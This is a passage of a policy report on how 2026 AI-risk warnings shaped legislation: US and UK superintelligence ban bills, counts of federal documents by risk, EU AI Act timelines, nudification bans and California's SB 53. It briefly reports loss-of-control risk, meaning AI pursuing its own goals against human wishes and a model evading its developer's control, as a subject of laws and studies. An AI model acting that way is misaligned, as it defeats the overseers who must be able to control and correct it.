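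The ban's definition of superintelligence could be its weak point. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the ban would cover systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is close to what many people mean by AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence. On the day the ban was announced, OpenAI's president said that the model his company had just released might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. A law meant to prevent a future danger could therefore forbid products already on sale, depending on who measures them.

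Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, and even sympathetic campaigners hesitated. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had backed the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach.

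Competition with China also returned to the debate that week. On 22 September, shortly before President Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington, Trump told the United Nations that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The next day, technology chief executives urged the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Sanders took the opposite position to Trump, asking him to use the summit with Xi to agree limits on AI, including a ban.

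Most of the formal activity after that happened outside the committees in charge of technology. On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Its chairman was Hawley, who had remained interested in the issue since his licensing proposal three years earlier. On 5 October, the New York city council heard from Coxon and other former insiders. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the companies' representatives couldn't tell the council how large the risk was.

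Governors also responded. Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up the implementation of an existing law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan. The warnings came at a convenient time for both men, who are possible presidential candidates, and for the many Democrats who promised to act in 2027 if they won.

### Britain: a campaign's own bill

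In Britain the campaign almost certainly came first. By 30 July, nearly six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than 125 lawmakers supported ControlAI's call to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. ControlAI then drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced some weeks before the American text appeared. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban superintelligence, back the ban with new criminal offences, provide for monitoring of the steps that lead to superintelligence, and require the government to seek a worldwide agreement.

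The bill forbids systems that could do "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" by making human authorities ineffective. Sobel told the Commons that such a system would be a rogue power inside British data centres, and that the country had to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. Berger similarly asked for recognition of the threat and for serious investment so that Britain would stop depending on American and Chinese models. A listener can accept either argument without believing that AI threatens human extinction, which may be why so many parliamentarians could sign up.

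Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without government support. After Coxon's post, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of models that are out of control.

### After the midterms

Democrats won the House in the November elections and would control it from January 2027. On 18 November they elected Lieu chairman of their caucus, the fourth-ranking post. He wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ended and said this was possible. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, four months after he introduced it.

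By then the dispute over the bills was more about who should regulate AI than whether it could kill everyone. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers risk reports, outside audits and incident reporting for the most advanced models. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding substantive duties in those areas. It grew out of a draft they published in June, before the hack. Its number, H.R. 9925, is only eight after that of Lieu's bill, so it probably reached the House within days of his.

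Obernolte and Lieu, who co-led the House's AI task force in the previous Congress, now disagree over whether states should be able to exceed federal rules. Lieu said he would reject a limit on states, and was drafting his own bill on testing and audits. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the FRONTIER Act a minimum that states could exceed, but the new bill text had not appeared by the end of the month.

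## Which risks became law

None of the American bills that followed the hacks and warnings of 2026 had become law by the end of November. Congress had already legislated on AI many times, though mostly in places where few newspaper readers would look. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) examined the AI legislation Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. AGORA is an archive of AI laws and policies belonging to CSET, the think tank behind *Contending Frames*.

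They found 147 documents, each either an entire law or a single section on AI within a longer one. Of these, 111 come from the annual defence authorisation acts, which set policy and spending limits for the Pentagon. The other 36 come from 19 laws, some mainly about other subjects, such as energy conservation or airports.

AGORA's annotators label both risks and harms. They define a risk as a property that makes an AI system more or less dangerous, such as bias or a lack of transparency, and a harm as a real-world consequence, such as an injury. About twice as many documents address risks as harms. Security is the most common risk, followed by reliability and safety. The most common harms are damage to health or safety, violations of rights, and damage to infrastructure.

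These labels are broad. One security document orders an evaluation of cybersecurity products for the military's mobile devices. The safety label covers a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks and an effort to make military systems work without GPS. The rights label includes an investigation of Chinese AI companies that support camps in Xinjiang. None of the examples that Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam give concerns the biased hiring or policing software that newspapers were writing about.

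Most of the documents commission studies, pay for research and training, or bring officials and companies together. Very few set requirements that an AI system must meet. Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam suggest that Congress may have been more interested in harnessing AI than in addressing its downsides. Tikhonovsky similarly found in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* that the AI clauses in the defence act for fiscal 2025 did not substantially regulate the technology.

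### Risks that federal documents seldom mention

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that gives figures for the rarer risks. It covers 684 federal documents from AGORA, dating from January 2020 to January 2026. These include executive orders, agency documents and bills that never passed, so the figures measure official attention rather than law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recorded whether each document left out, briefly mentioned or covered in detail each of 24 risks. Detailed coverage usually meant at least a paragraph on what to do about the risk.

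| Risk | Documents that mention it (of 684) | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (48.5%) | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 (36.7%) | 41 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16.4%) | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (12.7%) | 37 |
| AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes | 38 (5.6%) | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5.3%) | 7 |

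Jobs rank far lower in the federal documents than in the news or in parliaments. In the 27-country news study, economic harm was far more common than existential risk. In the federal documents, worse jobs and uncontrolled AI were both rare and appeared about equally often. A separate category for AI that makes human work and creativity less valuable appeared in 16 documents, none of which covered it in detail.

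The figure for loss of control depends on which category is counted. The "dangerous capabilities" label applies to 123 documents, some of which must also be among the 38. It covers any system whose abilities could help cause mass harm, whether through criminal misuse or malfunction. A clause about chatbots and bioweapons would therefore count even if it didn't suggest that the AI might escape control.

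The figure for competitive dynamics looks too high. The label is meant for races that produce unsafe systems, but many of the 251 documents probably express only a wish to stay ahead of China. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which uses the same labels, reports that the models tended to count a risk as covered when a document only used governance language.

The study's appendix swaps the descriptions of the weapons and fraud categories. If the model used them as printed, the weapons figure would be 160 rather than 112.

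### From 147 documents to 25 laws

Stanford HAI counted whole laws and reached a much smaller total. The United States passed 25 national laws on AI between 2016 and 2025, more than any other member of the G20 group of large economies. South Korea came next with 17. Most of the gap between 25 and 147 comes from the unit. Congress passed five defence acts in the period that Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam studied, so their documents reduce to:

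5 defence acts + 19 other laws = 24 laws

American states were much more active. They passed fewer than ten AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, including 20 in California, 12 in Texas and 10 in New York. Stanford HAI counted only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it could have missed a state law on "automated decisions", just as the newspaper searches missed reports on unfair "algorithms". *AI Law Center* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Orrick, reported at the end of April that 13 states had enacted or substantially changed AI laws since its previous issue, on subjects including companion chatbots, deepfakes and the use of AI in health insurance.

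The federal government meanwhile turned towards deregulation. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required reports on advanced models and directed work on privacy, civil rights and the effects on workers. He then ordered agencies to drop measures that conflicted with a policy of American dominance in AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI rules in court, though the order left states free to legislate on child safety.

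Stanford HAI counted one AI-related federal regulation in 2016 and 58 in 2025, 28 of which came from the president's office. The 2025 total includes the order that removed Biden's rules, so the number of regulations stayed high even as companies' obligations shrank.

### Bias: a broad law, years late

The European Union's AI Act addresses more of the competing dangers than any other law in force, but its parts apply at different times. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a July 2026 amendment, determines much of that timing.

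| Rule | Danger | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on some uses, such as certain kinds of predictive policing | Bias and surveillance | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, with more for those that pose "systemic risk" | Misuse and loss of control | 2 August 2025 |
| Chatbots must identify themselves, and deepfakes need labels | Deception | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Sexual deepfakes | 2 December 2026 |
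| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | Bias, among others | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Duties for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law | Faulty products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The AI Act's high-risk duties are the strongest enacted response to the bias framing. For example, developers of hiring software must look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination. The duties were nine days from taking effect when the amendment appeared in the EU's official journal, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026).

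Lawmakers explained in the amendment that the technical standards were late, national authorities weren't ready, and the burden on companies was heavier than expected. They insisted they were not lowering protection. But someone rejected by biased software in early 2027 will have to rely on older discrimination law, without the duties the Act promised.

To check whether a program treats an ethnic minority worse, a company needs to know which applicants belong to that minority, but EU law restricts the use of such data. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems, and the amendment extends it, under strict conditions, to organisations that use those systems and to other AI developers. The amendment also postpones the duty to look for bias by 16 months.

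Colorado's law of May 2024 was among the first in the United States to target discrimination by algorithms in hiring, housing and medical care. In 2025 legislators tried to narrow it, failed to agree and postponed the main compliance dates to mid-2026. Texas legislators introduced a sweeping bill, but the final act dropped most obligations on private companies and kept a ban on certain discriminatory uses. In Congress, none of the algorithmic bias bills listed in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (February 2026) had advanced beyond introduction.

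Bias was a regular theme in newspapers by 2018. The main European duty on bias will apply more than nine years later, if the EU keeps to its new date.

### Sexual deepfakes: from outrage to a ban in a year

The ban on nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, moved much faster. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act to simplify it. Early in 2026 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced non-consensual nude images of real people, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the worldwide outrage that followed. Members of the European Parliament asked for the ban in March, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators agreed on it by May, and it has applied since 2 December.

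This is the clearest case in which alarming news came shortly before a law and plausibly caused it. The same regulation postponed the bias duties and introduced the new ban. Volume of coverage doesn't explain the difference, since bias alone appeared in more articles in the 27-country study than the whole group of harms that includes sexual images. A better explanation is that the victims were identifiable, hardly anyone would publicly defend the product, and honest companies had little to lose from a ban, whereas duties to test hiring software impose costs on thousands of firms.

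The ban also covers a general image generator if its developer could foresee that people would use it to make such images and took no reasonable measures to prevent this. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU.

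Congress acted on the same harm earlier, with the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. It was the only bill on Steptoe's list to become law, though the list is selective.

### Loss of control: assess and disclose

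Two laws now address the kind of catastrophe that extinction warnings describe, though neither is specifically about extinction. One is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission's 2021 draft contained no such duties. Negotiators agreed on them in December 2023, months after the pause letter and the extinction statement. If those warnings helped shape any law, it was most likely this one, but ChatGPT had also made a law without rules for such models look out of date. The Commission began to enforce the Act in August 2026.

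California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists a model evading its developer's control as one possible cause.

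SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which he commissioned, came out in June 2025, before SB 53 passed. It warned of "irreversible harms", including biological and nuclear misuse, and recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules prohibit building a more powerful model. The EU rules took effect and SB 53 passed in 2025, when governments were dropping the word "safety" and public warnings had faded. The legal work had begun earlier, when concern was greater, so comparing each year's laws with the same year's headlines would show no connection.

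The federal government's closest equivalent is in the defence act for fiscal 2026. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project that runs AGORA, the act creates a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that approach AGI. The committee must propose ways to reduce the risks and assess what America's adversaries can do. Its work ends in December 2027. As in the House hearing on China, lawmakers addressed loss of control and competition together.

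### Weapons, jobs and competition

Congress has not passed the ban on autonomous weapons that campaigners wanted in 2015, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for military purposes. American defence acts often mention AI weapons, but usually as something to buy, test or defend against, and they mostly create programmes and require reports. The act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report regularly to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 act sets up a working group to strengthen American makers of small drones. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) expected that act to influence the use of AI in war for decades.

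There is even less legislation on jobs. The enacted documents in AGORA include an order to study how smart manufacturing technology affects manufacturing jobs. A 2025 presidential order promotes AI education for young people. A bill that would require large companies to report layoffs due to AI had not advanced by February 2026. The EU's rules on employment cover whether software selects and manages workers fairly, but not whether it replaces them. This resembles the pattern in parliamentary speeches, where politicians called for training and investment far more often than for compensation.

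Among the risks of AI, Congress has gone furthest in legislating on competition with rival countries. The defence act for fiscal 2026 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from its systems. It also allows the Treasury to prohibit American investment in certain foreign AI projects. Unlike most AI clauses in the annual defence acts, both measures impose firm restrictions, and they limit dealings with rival countries rather than what American developers may build.

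### Do laws reveal priorities?

Counts of enacted measures are weak evidence of which AI risks worry lawmakers most. Hung and colleagues point out that their method gives a narrow clause the same weight as a major executive order. One of their documents is a section on a National Weather Service fellowship programme, in a law about floods.

Counting statutes instead understates what became law, because defence acts absorb other bills. The National AI Initiative Act, which set up the government's main programme for AI research, became law as one division of the defence act for fiscal 2021. In February 2026, Steptoe listed a bill for a "National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute" as only introduced, although the defence act signed two months earlier had already authorised institutes under that name. That act also contains powers over investment much like those in another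 bill that Steptoe listed as pending.

Congress also passes a defence act every year, whatever is in the news. These acts explain why security is the most common risk in AGORA, since a Pentagon bill will always have clauses on securing its systems. The act for fiscal 2023 supplied more of the sample's AI documents than any other act. Congress passed it in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release and three months before the pause letter, so the public alarm of 2023 did not prompt that peak. Counting risks in only the 36 documents from other laws would give a fairer picture of what Congress chose to take up.

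Hung and colleagues found that enacted measures took up to 664 days to go from proposal to law, so a law may respond to headlines from nearly two years earlier, or to none. Bills that most members support can also fail for lack of time. The National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) describes the defence act as the last likely vehicle for AI bills in that Congress, and many were left out.

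Lawmakers can also act on a risk without naming AI. AGORA leaves out most general laws, which matters especially for bias and jobs. An American employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks civil-rights law whether a manager or a program makes the choice, and unemployment insurance covers workers whom software replaces. Fewer existing laws cover loss of control. So a small number of AI documents on loss of control more likely means that little law exists, while a small number on discrimination may mean that legislators thought the existing rules were enough.
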